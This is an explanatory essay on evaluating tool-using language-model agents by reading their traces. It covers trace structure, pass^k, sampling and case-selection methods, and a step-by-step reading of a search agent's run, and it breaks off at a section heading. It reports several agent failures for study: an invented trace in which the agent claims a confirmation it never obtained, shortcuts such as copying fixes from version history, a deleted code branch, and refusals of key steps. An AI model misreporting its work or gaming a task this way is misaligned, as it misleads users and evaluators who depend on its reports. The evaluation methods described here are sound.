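# Reading the reasoning traces of tool-using language models as a form of evaluation

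## What a trace contains and what an accuracy score leaves out

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own, it can only write text. Developers turn it into an *agent* by running it in a loop. The model writes a request for a tool, such as a web search or a few lines of code, a surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. People use agents to research questions, repair software, handle customers' requests and look for weaknesses in computer systems. Evaluators mostly judge an agent by the outcome of each attempt, such as whether the answer was right or the software worked. Each attempt also leaves a record of how the agent got there, and reading those records is another form of evaluation. It is slower than marking answers and depends more on the reader's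 judgement, but it can help answer questions that a score leaves open, such as whether an agent found an answer or guessed it.

### The record of a run

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a *trace* is the full record of a run. Other writers call a run a trial or an episode, and a trace a transcript, log or trajectory. The *scaffold* is everything developers add to a model to make it an agent, including the prompts, the tools and the control code that runs the loop and decides when to stop it. A bad search tool can make a good model look bad, because evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

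Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write the trace of a search agent as a sequence:

$$\xi = (\tau_1, a_1, o_1, \tau_2, a_2, o_2, \ldots, \tau_T, a_T)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the model's *written reasoning* (also known as chain of thought), the text it produces at step $t$ before it acts. The action $a_t$ is either a tool call or the final answer, and the observation $o_t$ is what the tool returned. At every step the model works from the question and everything earlier in the sequence. A run normally ends with an answer, but it can end without one if the agent reaches a cap on steps, a tool breaks, or the text outgrows the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once.

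That sequence is only the middle of the record. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also includes the inputs before it and the outputs after it. The inputs are the task instructions, the tool descriptions and any standing instructions from the model's provider. These come from different parties, so it can take some work to reconstruct the exact text the model received. The work is usually worthwhile, because a reader can't tell whether an agent broke a rule without knowing whether anyone gave it the rule. The outputs are the final submission and the grading, including the grader's own instructions and its decision.

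When an agent changes things in the world, its report of what it did is separate from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its trace by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome, in Anthropic's usage, is whether the airline's database now holds a reservation. An *outcome score* is a mark for the final answer or final state alone, such as accuracy or pass rate.

### A two-step question in tagged form

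*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained small open models to answer factual questions using a search engine. The layout of their traces has since become common, and *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the canonical example of a search agent's trace. Pairs of tags divide the text into four types of block: think, search, information and answer. The model writes all of these except the information blocks, which the surrounding program fills in.

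An invented example is the question of which town the architect of the Velden lighthouse died in. In the first think block, the model might write, "I need to find out who designed the lighthouse, and then where that person died." It then opens a search block with the query "Velden lighthouse architect". When the model closes the search block, the program stops it, sends the query to the search engine and pastes the top passages (three, in most of the Search-R1 experiments) into an information block. One passage names Ida Marck as the architect, and another describes a later restoration by Jon Hale. In the second think block, the model picks out Marck and notes that her place of death is still missing, so it searches for that in the second search block. The new information block contains an obituary that gives Marck's place of death as Orsholm. The model repeats this fact in the last think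 block and writes only "Orsholm" in the answer block.

A *supported answer* follows from what the agent retrieved or computed during the run. A reader can check this step by step, using the criteria Zhou and colleagues list: whether each search follows from the thought before it, whether each thought properly uses the passages just returned, and whether the answer follows from the last thought.

Even a trace this simple can be misread. The Search-R1 prompt tells the model to reason inside a think block every time it receives new information, so the presence of a think block shows only that the model followed the format. If the model stops without searching or answering, the control code inserts the line "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." Because the line is in the first person, it looks as if the model noticed a mistake.

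Jin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. They rewarded only final answers that matched the reference, so the training favoured well-chosen queries and careful reading of the passages only insofar as these led to right answers.

### From seven steps to hundreds

The alternation of reasoning and acting is older than the tags. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined two existing practices. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model reasoned at length but looked nothing up, so an invented fact early on could spoil everything after it. In act-only systems, a model issued commands without writing down any plan. ReAct added another type of action, the "thought", which changes nothing outside the model but stays in the text and so can guide later steps. The model needed no special training. Its prompt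 contained a few traces that people had written (six for one set of questions, three for another), and it continued in the same manner. It could fetch the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, jump to the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. ReAct cut runs off after seven steps on one set of questions and five on the other.

A trace of that size is quick to read. The loop is still basically the same, but traces have become much longer. The six search agents that Liu and Zhu compared in 2026 made a median of 14 to 33 searches per question, depending on the agent, under a cap of 128 turns. *LongSearchEval* (2026) gives averages of about 18 to 36 rounds per run across 16 models. The 1,243 failed search runs that Liang, Liu and colleagues collected in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.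 Tools returned around three quarters of that text, and the agent's own reasoning came to about 15,000 tokens.

Coding runs can be longer still. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave agents three hours per task in a command-line environment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 37 steps on the tasks it solved in one large group, while MiniMax M3 took a median of 218 across the whole benchmark. Trace length therefore depends partly on the model, and a long trace does not by itself show that a task is hard.

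### How evaluators mark the end of a run

For short factual answers, the simplest method is *exact match*, in which a program checks whether the agent's answer is the same string as a reference answer, usually after standardizing capitals and punctuation. It is quick and gives the same result every time, but it marks "the town of Orsholm" wrong if the reference is "Orsholm".

Evaluators grade code with *unit tests*, small programs that run the agent's code and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from Python projects, accepts a repair only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass. When an agent acts on records, a program can inspect them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents with simulated customers. It compares the database at the end of the conversation with the single correct end state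 and checks that the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. The agent scores one if both checks succeed and zero otherwise.

When right answers vary too much in wording for a string comparison, evaluators use a *grading model*, a language model that compares the agent's answer with the reference and marks it right or wrong. Liu and Zhu scored their search agents this way. A grading model can handle an answer like "the town of Orsholm", but its verdicts can vary from one run to the next, and someone has to check them against human marks.

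A grading model can also read more than the answer. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares two judges. The first receives only the customer's goal and the agent's final reply, with an instruction not to report a fault merely because it can't verify a step. The second receives every thought, tool call and result, with the instruction that "a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure". Only the first judge produces an outcome score in the sense used here.

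Some benchmarks give partial credit rather than only a pass or fail. On 30 of the tasks that Li and colleagues set, agents averaged 0.22 when they had to finish a task to earn anything and 0.65 when graders credited intermediate progress. Partial credit is still based on results, though, and two agents can reach the same intermediate result by very different routes.

Then there is luck. The same agent may get the same question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, because a model's output varies from run to run. The τ-bench team therefore proposed *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all of $k$ attempts at a task succeed. An older measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of them does. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ succeed, the estimates are

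$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which evaluators then average over tasks. The brackets count the ways of choosing $k$ attempts. Suppose an agent gets the lighthouse question right in 6 runs out of 8. There are 56 ways to pick three of the eight runs, and in 20 of them all three are right, so pass^3 is 20/56, or about 36%. Only two runs failed, so every group of three contains a success and pass@3 is 100%. A developer who can check candidate solutions and keep the one that works may care about the second figure. An airline's customers would care about the first.

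Pass^k can distinguish between agents with equal accuracy. An agent that always succeeds on three quarters of its tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^3 of 75%. If it instead had a 75% chance of success on each attempt at every task, its pass^3 would be about 42%. The formulas assume that each attempt starts from the same state, a condition that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states explicitly. If the first attempt cancels a booking and nobody restores it, the agent faces a different task on its second attempt.

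Consistency is not the same thing as a good method, however. An agent that guesses "Orsholm" in all eight runs has a perfect pass^k.

### Right answers and sound paths

An answer can be right or wrong, and the steps that led to it can be sound or unsound. All four combinations occur, and the lighthouse question can illustrate each of them.

| | Sound path | Unsound path |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The agent finds Marck, finds the obituary and answers "Orsholm". | The search for Marck's death returns nothing useful, and the agent answers "Orsholm" anyway. |
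| **Wrong answer** | The agent finds a respectable reference work that gives the wrong town, and follows it. | The agent takes Hale, the restorer, for the architect and answers with the town where Hale died. |

Accuracy merges the two cells in each row, which is most misleading for the off-diagonal cells. When the model answers correctly after a failed search, it may be using knowledge from its training data, or it may have guessed the biggest town in the region. The trace often doesn't show which, but it does show that the search contributed nothing. When an answer is marked wrong despite a sound path, the source may be bad, or the answer may be right and the reference out of date.

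Neither case is new. *ReAct* had already sorted correct answers into those with correct reasoning and those with invented facts, with a separate category for good answers that didn't match the reference wording. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on medical records, also describes both mixed cases. The worry there is that an agent may reach the correct verdict after skipping the decisive check for that patient.

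Soundness is broader than support. The two mostly coincide for a search agent, but they can differ for an agent that has rules to follow. τ-bench acknowledges that a full score may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful conversation. Its example is an agent that processes the correct return, and so leaves the database in the correct state, but doesn't first get the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy requires.

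Suppose two search agents, A and B, each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. A reader reads the traces for the correct answers and counts how many of those answers are supported.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and supported | 57 | 35 |
| Right but unsupported | 3 | 25 |
| Wrong | 40 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |

The two agents tie on a leaderboard, but they may not tie on questions whose answers are unlikely to be in any model's training data, such as questions about last week's events or a company's private files. If their unsupported answers came from memory or luck, Agent A could lose about 3 points on such questions and Agent B as many as 25. This is a worst case, since an agent that relies on memory when it can might search properly when it has to. Still, the prediction is specific enough to test, and the accuracy figures alone give no reason to make it. CliniCARE-Bench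 includes a similar comparison in its scoring. It reports accuracy, then accuracy counting only runs free of procedural defects, and calls the difference the defect gap. The numbers for A and B are invented, but real search agents do give correct answers that their searches don't support.

### What people infer from a score

People almost always want a benchmark score for what they can infer from it. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish three such inferences, each of which can fail separately.

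Inferring capability from a score means assuming that an agent with a high score can do what the test was meant to measure, and that an agent with a low score can't. The score overstates capability when the agent uses a *shortcut*, a way of passing without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent may copy a human programmer's fix from the project's version history. The score understates capability when something other than a lack of ability causes the agent to fail. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists refusals, trouble with tools and bugs among the reasons for failed attempts, and a pass rate counts them all the same way.

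Inferring practical usefulness from capability can fail even when a test measures a real ability, because the job may involve messier websites, longer tasks, or standards that the test didn't apply. For example, code can pass every unit test and still not be good enough for any maintainer to accept into a project.

People use accuracy scores to predict runs that haven't happened yet, often on tasks where nobody will have an answer key, so it matters a good deal whether the method that worked on the test will be available again. When the user has a single answer and can check it, how the agent got it seems not to matter.

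An outcome score gives the least support to the inference that a capable agent is safe to use. An agent may complete its task but do harm along the way, and failures with the same score can differ greatly in severity. Kirgis and colleagues compare two coding agents that both score zero, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted an entire branch of the project's code.

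## Setting the question and choosing which traces to read

An evaluation soon produces more text than anyone will read. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give an example in which agents attempt 40 cybersecurity tasks ten times each, producing 400 traces. If these were as long as the average failed search run collected by Liang and colleagues, they would total about 26 million tokens. A reader therefore picks a few dozen, and that choice limits the conclusions they can draw. Someone who reads only the failed traces can learn a lot about why an agent fails, but not whether its correct answers were supported.

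Dubois and colleagues decide the purpose of the analysis before reading any traces. The question may be whether the agent can solve the tasks or whether the evaluation worked as intended. In their example, scores were lower than expected, so they read the low-scoring runs and found the agent declining to carry out key steps that it described as "too dangerous". Reading low-scoring runs is a good way to find refusals, but it would miss successful shortcuts, which by definition are scored as passes.

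Which runs to include also depends on the question. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before they began, which makes sense for comparing how often different models refuse. But someone who wants to know why a search agent so often stops without an answer should not remove them.

### One case, a rate or a cause

Kirgis and colleagues use *validity target* to mean the inference that an analyst wants to check, and argue that it sets the "burden of proof". Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database. A few incidents are enough to show that it does. Deletions are rare and a person can confirm one quickly, so false alarms take little time to rule out and the evaluator should focus on not missing any deletions.

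Claims that something can happen need little evidence. One carefully checked trace is enough to establish that a search agent sometimes answers from memory after its searches fail. It doesn't matter whether the reader found that trace at random, with a keyword search or through a colleague's tip.

A claim about a rate, such as "the agent does this in a tenth of its runs", is harder to support because it needs a sample in which every run had a known chance of selection. Ten cases from a keyword search don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many cases the keywords missed. Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few refusals, but they missed others that the models had worded differently.

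A causal claim also needs a comparison. If 80% of an agent's failed runs open with a vague query, the query isn't necessarily the cause, because 80% of its successful runs may open with one too. Reading more failures won't show whether they do. Kirgis and colleagues add that labelling errors in either direction can distort an estimate of cause, whereas someone looking for incidents can tolerate many false alarms.

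### Random samples and rare behaviour

When a reader doesn't yet know what to look for, a random sample is a good start, because it shows what the agent ordinarily does. For example, *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that shop on a user's behalf, drew 200 runs uniformly at random from its main evaluation, across both experimental conditions and five families of models. One researcher then read a subset without any scheme, noting where the agent departed from what the user had asked for. Later analyses targeted the behaviours that recurred.

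Very small random samples are less reliable. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, an article for political scientists, simulated this with a variable that ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. They drew 500 random samples of 1,000 cases and 500 random samples of five. Both sets were right on average, but the means of the large samples had a standard deviation of about 0.009, compared with about 0.128 for the small ones. The mean of any single sample of five may therefore be far from the true mean. Seawright and Gerring conclude that researchers who can study only about that many cases should choose them deliberately. That is reasonable for countries, which can take months each to study. A trace might take an hour, so an evaluator can often read enough of them for random selection to work.

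How many is enough depends on how rare the behaviour is. If it occurs in a share $p$ of runs, and the reader draws $n$ traces independently, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Each trace lacks the behaviour with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the formula takes what is left.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 50 traces | Traces needed for a 95% chance |
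|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

Reading fifty randomly chosen traces takes a solid week, and more than a third of the time it will still miss a behaviour that occurs in one trace in fifty. A sample that size is very unlikely to include a behaviour that occurs in one trace in a thousand. Database deletion is about that rare, so the evaluator looking for it is better off searching every trace for the deletion command.

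The same formula shows how common a behaviour could still be when a reader finds no examples of it. Setting the chance of missing the behaviour, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is about $-p$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for $n$ above 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. A reader who finds no invented sources in 50 traces can say with 95% confidence that the agent invents sources in less than about 6% of runs. That limit might be acceptable for a pub quiz, but surely not for legal research.

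All of this assumes that the reader recognizes the behaviour whenever it appears. If a tired reader catches it four times out of five, the chance of noticing a 2% behaviour in 50 traces drops from 64% to 55%. Reading only part of a trace also lowers the chance of noticing it. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some traces in full and only the start and end of others, or reading about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. This lets a reader cover more runs in the same time, but the reader will miss a lapse in the middle of a long search, so "none in 50" should refer only to the parts that somebody read.

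### Sampling by group, and putting the weights back

A plain random sample will mostly contain the most common kinds of traces. An evaluator can instead divide the runs into groups, or *strata*, and draw at random within each. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling from each score category and across the range of trace lengths, and taking extra traces from rare groups that matter. They give the example of a chatbot for which mental health crises make up 5% of conversations. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about five of these, too few to learn much from.

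The most obvious way to divide runs is by outcome, and people tend to read the failures and skip the passes. This misses problems in passing runs. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports that Sahoo and colleagues found a deficient process, such as blind retries, skipped verification or disordered work, in 10.7% of the passing coding-agent runs they examined. Trace length is also related to outcome. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites work by Majgaonkar and colleagues in which longer and more variable traces often went with failure, so a reader who picks long traces is partly picking failures.

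Sampling by group distorts the totals, so the reader has to correct them afterwards. Suppose a search agent has made 2,000 runs, of which 600 failed and 1,400 passed. The reader draws 60 failures and 40 passes at random, and finds that the agent cited a page it never opened in 12 of the failures and 2 of the passes. Weighting each group by its share of all runs gives an estimated rate of 9.5%. The unweighted rate is 14%, which is too high because failures make up 60% of the sample but only 30% of the runs.

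It would also be wrong. Failures make up 60% of the traces read but only 30% of the runs. The right estimate weights each group by its true size:

$$\hat p = \frac{600}{2000}\times\frac{12}{60} + \frac{1400}{2000}\times\frac{2}{40} = 0.3\times 0.20 + 0.7\times 0.05 = 0.095.$$

So the behaviour occurs in about 9.5% of runs, or roughly 190 of the 2,000. After weighting, failed runs account for about 120 of these cases and passing runs for about 70, so more than a third occur in runs that got full marks. This is easy to miss in the unweighted sample, where 12 of the 14 cases are failures.

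The figure of 70 is shaky because it rests on two traces. A 95% interval for the rate among passes runs from about 0.6% to 17%, or from under ten runs to nearly 240. Another day of reading would be better spent on passes, even though the reader would learn more per hour from failures. Taking extra failures gave the reader a better look at the failures, but the overall estimate is no more precise than a simple random sample of 100 would have given.

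Weighting corrects only for the sizes of the groups. If the reader had chosen the 60 failures because they looked interesting, the 20% would apply only to interesting-looking failures, and multiplying it by 0.3 would not correct for that selection.

### Why five runs of one question are not five traces

Evaluators usually run each task several times, so many of the traces they collect are similar. Five runs on the lighthouse question share the same wording, the same search results and quite possibly the same misleading page about the restorer. A reader learns less about the agent in general from those five runs than from one run on each of five questions.

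Statisticians measure the resemblance with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that lies between questions rather than between repeated attempts at the same question. At 0, two attempts at the same question are no more alike than attempts at different questions, and at 1 they always get the same score. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) estimated it from 64 attempts per question. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, it was 0.662 on the second level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, and 0.304 on the third and hardest level. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires searching for facts and combining them, it was about 0.74 for GPT-4o with web search and about 0.50 for GPT-5, which was more accurate. These models are old now, but the values vary too much to assume that one measured for a given agent and benchmark will hold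 for another.

If $n$ traces come in groups of $m$ per question, and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent traces. Take $\rho$ as 0.5. Fifty traces made up of five runs on each of ten questions are then worth about 17. If none of them contains the behaviour, the upper limit is roughly 16%, not 6%. Sixty-four runs on a single question are worth about two.

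Those correlations are for right and wrong answers, and a behaviour can cluster more tightly than correctness does. In the extreme case, a shortcut exists on 2% of questions, perhaps because someone posted the answers online, and the agent takes it every time. A reader who takes one trace from each of 50 questions has a 64% chance of seeing it. A reader who takes five traces from each of ten questions has an 18% chance, for the same amount of reading. So to estimate a rate across tasks, it is better to draw the tasks first and then one run from each, and to add repeats only when the tasks run out.

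### Choosing traces because they are odd

Much of the advice in Dubois and colleagues is about where surprises are likely, not about rates. They point to very high or very low scores, runs that barely passed or barely failed, runs that hit a limit or a tool error, tasks with mixed results over repeated attempts, successes after suspiciously few steps, and agents that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. Seawright and Gerring's older list of ways to choose countries to study overlaps surprisingly with this one, and is more careful about what each choice is for.

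| Kind of case | For a search agent | What it might turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | A run of ordinary length with the usual result for that kind of question | How the agent normally reaches an answer |
| Diverse | A pass and a failure from each kind of question | The range of methods the agent uses |
| Extreme | The run with the most searches | Loops, broken tools, a question with no findable answer |
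| Deviant | A six-step question answered after one search | A shortcut, a remembered answer, a marking error |
| Most similar | A right and a wrong run on the same question | The step where the two runs parted |

An extreme case is far from the average on one measure. People often confuse it with a deviant case, which is far from what some model of the subject would predict. Seawright and Gerring's running example is wealth and democracy in 1995. Qatar and Saudi Arabia are extreme cases because they were at the bottom of the democracy scale. Singapore is a deviant case because it was much less democratic than its wealth would predict. Likewise, if an agent averages 20 searches with a standard deviation of 8, a run with 40 is extreme, but it isn't puzzling if the question chained together a dozen obscure facts. A run with 20 searches could be deviant if the question needed only one.

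Looking for deviant traces requires an expectation to compare them with, and a better expectation gives a different list of traces. In Dubois and colleagues' last category, models solve hard tasks but fail easy ones, so the expectation is a ranking of tasks by difficulty from an outside source. If the ranking is poor, the list will be full of tasks that were never hard.

Kirgis and colleagues used this kind of selection on the airline version of τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents. They first scanned the traces for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. The second pattern is a good clue because more capable agents should seldom do worse on a fair task. They used these traces to work out what a faulty task looks like, then checked all 50 tasks by hand and concluded that 25 had errors or ambiguities. Because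 they checked every task, and not only the suspicious ones, one half is a usable rate for the whole set.

Trace readers have their biggest advantage in the most-similar design. To compare a rich country with a poor one, a political scientist would like two countries that are alike in everything else, but no such pair exists. Seawright and Gerring use a statistical model to find approximate matches, and their own crude version pairs Costa Rica with Benin. An evaluator who runs the same agent on the same question eight times, and gets six right answers and two wrong ones, already has exact matches, because the model, scaffold, question and tools are identical. On the lighthouse question, the reader can compare a right run with a wrong one and look for the first difference that matters, perhaps that one agent opened the page about Marck and the other opened the page about Hale. Everything after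 that first difference differs too, so the pair suggests a cause but doesn't prove it.

A run that barely passed or failed is closest to what Seawright and Gerring call an *influential* case, where a small change would shift the overall result. They think such cases are worth checking mainly in small and medium-sized samples, and the same is true of benchmarks. One doubtful mark moves the score by two percentage points on a benchmark of 50 tasks but hardly matters on one with thousands, unless the same doubt affects a whole group of tasks.

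Researchers often mix several of these methods. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tested whether coding agents could still fix a program after it had been rewritten without changing what it did. The researchers read 20 traces closely. They picked 12 by hand, for features such as widely varying results, a sharp drop in performance, a jump in steps or cost, or a single failure among 20 rewritten versions. For the other eight, a language model searched 115 failing traces for signs that the rewriting had contributed to the failure, and people drew up the shortlist from its output. Those eight can show how rewriting a program leads an agent to fail, but not how often, because they were selected for signs that it had.

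Choosing odd traces generally has this drawback. Seawright and Gerring defend the study of extreme cases against the usual complaint about biased samples, provided the researcher keeps the ordinary cases in view as background. For traces, this can be as simple as reading a few typical runs alongside every strange one. Otherwise, a reader can easily mistake a habit the agent has in all its runs, such as repeating a query twice, for the explanation of the odd one. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare rules for picking cases, and found that the rules differed strongly in how reliably they led to valid causal conclusions.

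### Letting a program choose

A program can also choose which traces to read. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that when a few examples are used to summarize a large dataset, they should include both *prototypes*, which are typical of the data, and *criticisms*, which show what the prototypes leave out. The usual approach was to pick prototypes, but in their view these are rarely enough alone because readers over-generalize from them.

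Their method needs a number $k(x,y)$ for how similar any two items are. For traces, that would normally come from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Given $n$ traces and a set $S$ of $m$ prototypes, the method relies on the function

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in S} k(x,x_j).$$

The first term is the average similarity of $x$ to the whole collection, and the second is its average similarity to the prototypes. Where $f$ is well above zero, the collection has many traces like $x$ and the prototypes include too few. The program chooses prototypes one at a time, each time adding the trace that brings the set of prototypes closest to the collection. It then picks as criticisms the traces for which $f$ is furthest from zero, with an extra term that stops it from choosing several near-copies.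 *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) describes criticisms as points that the prototypes model poorly.

In a small pilot, people assigned a photograph of an animal to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox, after seeing examples of each. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen examples and 56% with all the images. Seeing all the images was therefore no better than seeing a random selection. But there were only four participants, as Jitkrittum (2017) pointed out, and the difference between 87.5% and 75% could easily be noise.

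It's unclear how well this carries over to traces. Photographs of foxes with similar embeddings look alike, but the embedding of a long trace may mostly reflect its subject. The program will then pick one trace about lighthouses and one about football, when the reader wanted one in which the agent checked its sources and one in which it didn't. Embedding only the sequence of actions might help. The formula also gives a single trace unlike all the others a value of only about $1/n$, so the method is suited to finding a neglected minority and may well miss a one-off disaster. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection* uses embedded traces for a more modest purpose, picking a subset of tasks that represents the agent's range of behaviour, so that developers can retest an agent after each change without rerunning every task.

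### When to stop reading

An evaluator who wants to show that a behavior can happen may stop reading at the first case that survives checking. To claim that the behavior is rare or absent, the evaluator has to set the number of traces before starting. This means deciding what rate would matter and reading enough traces that a behavior occurring at that rate would probably appear at least once. For a rate of 2%, that takes 149 traces.

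Stopping at a convenient moment can bias an estimate of a rate. Suppose a reader stops at the first case and reports one divided by the number of traces read. If the true rate is 2%, these reports will average about 8%, because cases found early by luck give very high estimates. Fixing the number of traces in advance avoids this bias. With 100 independent traces, a rate of about 10% has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes 400 traces. Many questions don't need the smaller margin. For example, a developer who learns that an agent invents sources in between 4% and 16% of runs already knows to fix it.

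When the aim is to find out what kinds of behaviour occur, the usual advice is to read traces in batches and stop when a batch shows no new kind. A tired reader may misjudge this, so a count helps. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good divides the number of kinds seen in exactly one trace by the number of traces read, which gives roughly the number of new kinds to expect per additional trace. If three kinds have each appeared once in 60 traces, the reader should expect about one new kind in the next 20. There is no agreed number of traces that is enough for every study, and Dubois and colleagues list as still open the related question of how many traces it takes to validate an automated reader.

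A pattern that the reader notices in the first batches needs to be tested on fresh traces. Seawright and Gerring make the same point about case studies: a design that suits exploring is often wrong for confirming, and a researcher who has moved from one to the other should either change the design or admit that the cases were chosen before the hypothesis. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), which developed a set of labels for the actions of customer-service agents, set aside 20 of its 456 traces, unopened, for a later evaluation. The researchers built and audited the labels on six batches of 32 with no overlap, and the first batch produced 973 labelled occurrences. That left 244 traces for applying the labels. An evaluator who has already read every trace can usually run the agent again to get new ones.

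## Reading a search agent's trace step by step

Reading a search agent's trace link by link, and asking the same few questions at each link, works better than starting at the top and stopping when something looks wrong. A link is the join between one block of the trace and the next. A long search is full of dead ends, failed queries and guesses that the agent soon drops. Most of these do no harm, while the step that ruins the run often looks sensible.

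### Five questions

| Question | What to compare | What a "no" looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan cover every constraint? | The question and the agent's searches | The agent never checks one of the clues |
| Does the query follow from the thought? | A think block and the search after it | The query is off the point, blank or a repeat |
| Does the next thought use what came back? | An information block and the think block after it | The thought ignores the passages, misreads them or adds to them |
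| Is the answer supported? | The answer and everything the agent retrieved | The answer is in the last thought but in none of the passages |
| Where is the first error, and does it spread? | Each claim and the later steps that rely on it | An early guess turns into a fact |

For the first question, the reader should list the constraints, which are the conditions the answer has to meet, before opening the trace. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li et al., 2026) calls constraints *parallel* if the agent can check each of them separately against the same candidate, and *sequential* if it has to settle one before it can check the next. The lighthouse question is sequential because the agent has to identify the architect before it can look up where the architect died. A mistake about the architect therefore carries into every later step.

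An agent can include a constraint in a query without using it to reach the answer. Sang and colleagues scored 750 runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web. When they counted the constraints that appeared in any query, the score ranked a correct run above a wrong run by the same agent 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When they counted only the constraints along the main chain of evidence leading to the answer, the figure rose to 76%. The reader should therefore follow each constraint through to the answer rather than count it as used when the agent first mentions it.

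Answering the last question requires a ledger of claims. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, built an automated auditor around such a ledger, and a person can keep the same one on paper. For each claim the answer depends on, the ledger records where the claim first appears, where the agent starts to treat it as settled, and which later steps use it. It also records whether the support in the trace is direct, weak, missing or conflicting.

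A claim may appear well before the agent treats it as settled. A name in a search query, for example, is only a candidate. It becomes a commitment when the agent builds on it, and the problem starts at that step if the agent hasn't yet checked the name. Wang, Feng and colleagues therefore don't count failed searches, tentative hypotheses or mistakes that the agent later corrects as errors.

### A right answer without support

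Here is an invented trace for a slightly harder version of the lighthouse question: in which town did the architect of the Velden lighthouse and the Tarnby customs house die? The reference answer is Orsholm.

| Step | Thought | Query | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I need the architect of both buildings, and then the place of death." | Velden lighthouse architect | A history of the lighthouse, which names Ida Marck as its only architect |
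| 2 | "Ida Marck designed both buildings. Next I need the place of death." | Ida Marck architect death | A career summary, which mentions that Marck opened an office in Orsholm in 1911 |
| 3 | "Marck died in Orsholm. I should confirm this." | Ida Marck Orsholm obituary | A tourist page about Orsholm, with nothing about Marck |
| 4 | "The sources confirm that Marck died in Orsholm." | None: the agent answers "Orsholm" | |

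Exact match gives this run full marks.

The plan in step 1 includes every constraint, but none of the queries covers the customs house. All three queries follow from the thoughts before them, and the errors are in the thoughts. In step 2, the agent takes the architect's name from the page and adds the customs house without evidence. In step 3, it treats the location of an office as the place of death, and in step 4 it reports a confirmation that it never got. "Orsholm" appears in the last thought and in two of the retrieved pages, but no page connects the town with Marck's death, so the answer is unsupported.

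The first error is harder to identify. The earliest unsupported claim is in step 2, about the customs house, but it matters very little. The lighthouse had only one architect, so it is enough to identify Marck, and the customs house would only have confirmed this. The claim in step 3 is the harmful one, because step 4 and the answer both depend on it. Two careful readers could disagree unless they have decided beforehand whether "first error" means the first unsupported claim or the first one that matters.

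Reading the trace step by step shows only that nothing the agent retrieved justified the answer, not whether the agent acted for the reasons it wrote down.

### Good queries, neglected results

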